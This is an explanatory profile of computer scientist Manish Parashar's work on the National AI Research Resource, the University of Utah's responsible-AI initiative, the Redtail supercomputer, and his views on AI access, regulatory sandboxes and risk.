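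*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had connected over 400 research teams and educators in 48 states after 18 months, and about 900 in all 50 states after two and a half years. Many people clearly wanted the resources, but these figures don't measure how much computing each team received or whether the pilot narrowed the gap with the large companies.

### NAIRR in late 2026

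In September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operator, the NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. Both belong to universities that had a member on the Task Force. The new centre will run the website, support users, coordinate the providers and gradually take over work from the pilot. OAC provides federal oversight, much as the Task Force's majority had recommended when it chose NSF as the home agency.

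Bruch puts the operator's award at $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, about an eighth of the $55–65 million the Task Force proposed. The operator's job is not identical to the one the Task Force proposed, because separate teams still handle parts of the pilot. NSF also barred the centre from using the award to buy or run the computers that researchers use, or to hold competitions for new ones, so that money has to come from elsewhere. One related source is a $100 million programme for regional AI computing hubs that NSF announced in August 2026, which the centre will help to coordinate with NAIRR.

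NAIRR's stated aims have changed too. The Task Force wanted it to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI. NSF's 2025 list keeps close equivalents of three of these aims, but replaces greater diversity with expanding and training the AI workforce. NSF now also presents the operations centre as a recommendation of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The project has continued under a new president, but with less emphasis on the unequal access that was central to the Task Force's case.

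Congress has not given NAIRR the permanent legal basis that the Task Force wanted as a first step. The House Science Committee approved a bill to do so, the CREATE AI Act, in September 2024, as Axios (2024) reported, but it did not become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced a new version in March 2025. The committee approved it 29–0 in June 2026, and in early September that vote was still the latest action listed in LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025).

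A Senate version would require NSF to establish NAIRR within a year of the bill becoming law. According to BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), senators introduced it in April 2026 and sent it to committee. Without such a law, NAIRR remains an NSF-led programme that a future administration could shrink or end more easily.

### Service awards

The Computing Research Association (CRA) gave Parashar its Distinguished Service Award in 2024. The announcement, Jean-Charles's *New CCC Council Member Manish Parashar Receives 2024 CRA Distinguished Service Award* (2024), credits him with co-chairing the NAIRR Task Force, working towards the computing reserve and playing a key role in creating the COVID-19 consortium. It also mentions his research on autonomic computing and his efforts to put computer science into practical use. The Association for Computing Machinery gave him its own Distinguished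 Service Award for 2025.

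## The University of Utah and responsible AI, 2020–2026

Parashar moved to the University of Utah to direct its SCI Institute while he was on assignment to NSF. The institute's announcement gives January 1, 2021 as the day he would join. Accounts that say 2020 probably refer to the year the university chose him. He was to spend some time in Utah each week until his NSF assignment ended.

Chris Johnson founded the institute, and Mike Kirby was its interim director when Parashar took over. Its researchers work on scientific computing, image analysis and visualization, which turns data into pictures that people can explore, such as a three-dimensional model of a heart built from a patient's scans. The institute had just over 185 faculty, staff and students when it announced Parashar's arrival, and his website now lists 200. It also includes the university's Center for High Performance Computing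 (CHPC), which has more than 2,000 users and collaborators, according to the University of Utah's *REDTAIL Takes Flight* (2026).

### Translational computer science

In 2019 Parashar and David Abramson, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, defined translational computer science. The name follows translational medicine, which applies laboratory findings to the treatment of patients. Under their definition, researchers put their results into use with a particular community as part of the project, and change the research based on what they learn.

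Ordinary applied research also starts from a practical problem, but it can stop much earlier. Suppose a team writes a program to forecast air pollution. An applied project could end with a paper showing that the forecasts match past measurements. In a translational project, the team would give the forecasts to schools deciding whether children should play outside. The team might then learn that schools need a forecast for their own neighbourhood by seven in the morning, and redesign the program to provide one. This takes longer, and somebody has to keep the program running after the paper is published.

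Parashar's website credits him and Abramson with pioneering the "formalization" of the idea. The word is fair, because computer scientists had delivered working systems to users long before 2019, as Parashar himself had with DAGH in the 1990s. He and Abramson added the argument that delivery is part of the research. Parashar made the same case for AI in a September 2025 interview with NJEdge, saying that work on Utah's practical problems "also contributes to advancing AI itself".

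### The National Data Platform

The National Data Platform, one of several data-sharing projects that Parashar has led, puts this approach into practice. Scientific data sit in thousands of places, and their owners often can't or won't hand them over to a central store. The platform therefore leaves the data where they are and adds shared services. *Exploring the Social Life of Data* (Atkins and Parashar, 2026) describes its two main parts. Each data provider runs an "endpoint", a connection that it controls, and a central Hub lets people search across all the endpoints.

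A study of smoke and asthma could use the platform as follows.

1. A county agency keeps its air-sensor readings on its own server and lists them in the catalogue at its endpoint.
2. The Hub indexes the descriptions of the readings, but doesn't need a copy of the readings themselves.
3. A researcher logs in to the Hub, searches by subject or by place, and finds the agency's entry.
4. The researcher opens a shared workspace and combines the readings with other data, software and computing power. The calculation can run close to the data, under the agency's rules.
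5. The researcher adds the finished data set to a catalogue so that others can find it.

The agency keeps control of the data but also remains responsible for hosting it. If it switches off its server, other researchers may be left with a description of data they can no longer get.

Finding data is also not enough, because a data set can be accurate but unsuited to the question. Atkins and Parashar give the example of government wage records, which are good evidence about employment and earnings from one quarter to the next but poor evidence about workers' skills if they leave out occupation, hours and education. A specialist would know this, but an AI agent searching an unfamiliar field might not, and could write a fluent analysis of unsuitable data.

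Their remedy is a "data-usage graph", which links each data set to related publications, people, software and other data sets. To build it, a language model reads research papers and classifies each one as using a data set or only mentioning it. The model has to keep the exact passage that supports each classification so that a person can check it. Someone looking at the wage records could then see who had used them, for what questions and with which other data.

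Atkins and Parashar acknowledge that popular data can be bad. A data set may be widely used because it is old or comes from a prestigious institution, and a good new one will have no history. They want the system to report "insufficient evidence" in such cases instead of giving a neutral score. They have built a prototype, but the paper gives no figures on how often the language model classifies papers correctly or whether the system leads researchers to choose better data.

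### The One-U Responsible AI Initiative

Parashar's largest programme at Utah is the One-U Responsible AI Initiative (One-U RAI), which the university launched in October 2023 with $100 million. The SCI Institute leads the initiative, which supports research on the environment, health care and wellness, and teaching and learning.

The university planned to raise some of the initial $100 million and redirect the rest from existing sources, according to KSL's *University of Utah launches $100M AI research initiative*. It would draw on donations, investment income and "returned overhead", the part of a research grant that covers a university's general costs. It would not use tuition fees.

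Parashar describes the initiative as having four pillars.

| Pillar | Aim | What the university has done |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Form teams from existing staff and new recruits | Made its first awards to faculty, postdoctoral researchers and visitors in autumn 2024 |
| Infrastructure | Give those teams computing and data | Planned $15 million of new equipment in three instalments |
| Collaboration | Help people from different disciplines work together | Set up working groups drawn from departments across campus |
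| Society | Involve the public in the work | Launched a consortium of academics, companies, government and residents in January 2025 |

The first $5 million of equipment gave CHPC nine times as many high-end graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in modern AI. The university expects further gains from each later instalment as new generations of GPUs become available.

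The research topics are local. Utah's cities lie in valleys where cold air can trap pollution for days, and the university has years of measurements for training forecasting models. It also has long-term groundwater records, which matter in a dry state. In education, Parashar has pointed to the gap in digital access between Utah's cities and its remote districts, and has asked how AI, besides being a subject to teach, could help teachers.

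More than 250 people attended the initiative's third annual symposium on October 6, 2026. By then the initiative had supported over 60 researchers and students and hosted or co-sponsored dozens of events, according to the One-U Responsible AI Initiative (2026). These totals measure the programme's activity, but not whether anyone in Utah has cleaner air, better health care or better teaching because of it, and three years may be too short to tell.

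### Chief AI officer

Parashar became the university's first chief AI officer on February 10, 2025. According to the University of Utah's *Manish Parashar appointed inaugural Chief AI Officer for U* (2025), he leads its AI strategy, promotes research and its practical use, builds partnerships with companies and other universities, and is responsible for keeping the university's AI work ethical. He advises the president, Taylor Randall, but reports to the provost, Mitzi Montoya. He remained director of the SCI Institute, which carries out much of the university's AI strategy.

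Deseret News linked the appointment to competition from China. Randall had recently told state lawmakers that China was moving ahead of the United States in AI and other critical technologies, and promised that the university would help close the gap. Parashar also sits on the Utah governor's AI advisory council.

### Redtail

The university's biggest investment in AI computing is Redtail, a supercomputer that came into service in summer 2026. It came out of a five-year, $50 million partnership between the university, the state of Utah and the Huntsman Family Foundation. The legislature contributed $15 million, and Brynn Ballard and Peter Huntsman also gave money. Hewlett Packard Enterprise supplied the computers and NVIDIA the GPUs. Parashar said the project took 18 months from the first conversations.

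Redtail has 264 GPUs, eight in each of its 33 computers. Each GPU has 141 gigabytes of memory. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 140 gigabytes, so the model alone would almost fill one GPU's memory. Training such a model takes several times as much memory, so the GPUs need fast connections to one another.

TOP500 (2026) ranked Redtail 159th in the world in June 2026. Caliburn, Parashar's machine at Rutgers, had entered the list at a similar rank ten years earlier, but reaching that rank now required about 21 times the speed.

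| | Caliburn, June 2016 | Redtail, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TOP500 rank | 167 | 159 |
| Calculations per second | 603 trillion | 12,850 trillion |
| Computers | 560 | 33, with 264 GPUs |
| Main funding | $10 million state award | $50 million partnership |

Redtail will probably slip down the rankings, as Caliburn did, and TOP500 has already published a newer list, *November 2026* (2026). In June, Redtail also ranked 76th in the world for energy efficiency, and fifth among American public universities, according to the SCI Institute's *Redtail, Utah’s AI Factory Supercomputer, Ranks Among Fastest and Greenest Systems*.

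The ranking depends on one large mathematical problem that suits machines like Redtail. On a second test, which moves much more data for each calculation, Redtail reached 163 trillion calculations a second, or 1.3% of its main score. Most supercomputers show a similar gap, a problem that motivated much of Parashar's earlier research.

### Who uses Redtail, and who controls it

The university calls Redtail a resource for the whole state. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) lists researchers, students, entrepreneurs and state agencies among the system's intended users. Public colleges and universities get access first, followed by government, schools and companies.

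The first call for projects, in July 2026, was open to staff at any of Utah's public colleges and universities, including people who had never used a supercomputer. Applicants sent a short proposal stating their goal, its expected benefit and their technical needs. A panel judged the proposals, and CHPC checked whether the recommended ones would work on the machine. Successful teams received six months of access and help from AI engineers. One of the first projects came from Justin Bosch, a geneticist at the University of Utah. The regular process, with reviews about every three months, was due to start in the autumn.

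HPE helped design and install Redtail as a complete system, but CHPC runs it. Parashar told Gayton (2026), in *University of Utah retains operational sovereignty with Redtail*, that CHPC's staff have administrator access, decide who gets time, bring in new users and monitor the machine. This gives the university control over daily use, but it still depends on HPE and NVIDIA for the technology and on the state and private donors for money. The university's July presentation doesn't cover who will own or pay for the machine after the five years.

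The interview is part of a video series on "sovereign AI" that the broadcaster theCUBE lists among its HPE events. A customer is unlikely to criticize HPE in such a series, so the interview is better evidence of how the university divides the work than of how independent it is.

### Access to computing and data

Parashar's most consistent public view is that many more people should be able to use advanced computing, the aim he had pursued on the NAIRR Task Force. When Redtail entered the rankings, he said that AI infrastructure should serve people "beyond a single lab, campus or company". In the NJEdge interview he made the same argument about data, citing the ocean video that smaller universities couldn't download. He also complained that the United States had "no cohesive national data strategy".

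Parashar expects AI to become infrastructure, "something embedded in everything we do". He has long wanted computing to work like the electricity supply, which people seldom think about until it fails. If AI does become a utility, whoever runs it will have a great deal of power over everyone else, a worry that critics of NAIRR had raised about the large cloud companies. Parashar told NJEdge that universities should collaborate with industry "to drive innovation" rather than compete with it.

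In an August 2025 article for Deseret News, Parashar welcomed America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's national strategy. He offered Utah as a model for carrying it out, citing the state's partnerships with companies, its shared computing and its plan to double power production. He mentioned fairness, accountability and transparency but named no specific danger from AI, and he ended with the goal of "ensuring America's AI dominance". Two years earlier, at the launch of One-U RAI, he had talked much more about what could go wrong. He may have said less about it in the article partly because he was presenting Utah's work as a fit for a plan about national leadership.

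### Regulatory sandboxes

Parashar supports regulatory sandboxes, in which a state relaxes some of its rules for a limited trial. Utah's Office of AI Policy can do this, and researchers can apply to it to test new systems. In a May 2025 interview with Gill (2025), in *The Rise of the Chief AI Officer*, he said that sandboxes let researchers experiment safely "without having to worry about regulations".

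The main objection is that those regulations exist to protect people, and a sandbox removes that protection from whoever takes part in the trial. For example, a sandbox could allow a chatbot to advise patients on doses of medicine in a state where only licensed professionals may do so. A wrong dose would harm a patient however small the trial was. A company might also use the sandbox mainly to avoid a rule it dislikes.

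Parashar answers that a controlled trial makes developers show that a system is safe before they release it widely, and catches mistakes while few people are exposed to them. This argument is good for the wider public but weaker for the patients in the trial, whose safety depends on the conditions the state sets, such as having a pharmacist check every dose. He did not explain in the interview what would count as showing that a system is safe, or who would decide.

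### The risks he names

At the launch of One-U RAI, Parashar warned that AI could be biased and could reinforce stereotypes and inequality. He also wanted to protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. He proposed checking data sets for bias before using them and setting up oversight that flags a suspicious use of AI so that someone can correct it. In KSL's *Here's how and why Utah is positioned to be a leader*, he said developers can consider the risks while building a product. He named privacy and fairness again in the May 2025 interview.

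When discussing AI's effect on work, Parashar has focused mainly on training. He told NJEdge that AI will affect almost every job and that people therefore need the skills to compete. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, announced a "pro-human" AI agenda in December 2025. KSL's *The pro-human pivot* examined whether the phrase was marketing or a real defence against job losses, and presented Parashar as one of two central figures in that debate.

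Parashar also thinks technologists spend too little time on how people will use what they build. He told NJEdge that the more important questions are often "Should we be doing this, and what are the ethical considerations?" He wants students to ask these questions early. He did not give an example of a system that nobody should build.

By November 2026 Parashar was also talking about research security. He told Gayton that universities have to balance protecting their research against sharing it for the public good, and that they need to be able to "turn the knob" because the right balance differs from project to project. Redtail helps with this indirectly, because open projects that move onto it free space in the university's older facilities for more work on sensitive data such as medical records.

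Parashar did not discuss catastrophic harm or humans losing control of AI in his 2023 launch interview, his two 2025 interviews or his Deseret News article. When Chris Nelson, the host of a University of Utah podcast, brought up *The Terminator* and malicious uses of AI, Parashar began his reply by saying he was "very optimistic", because AI can take in huge amounts of data and find patterns quickly.
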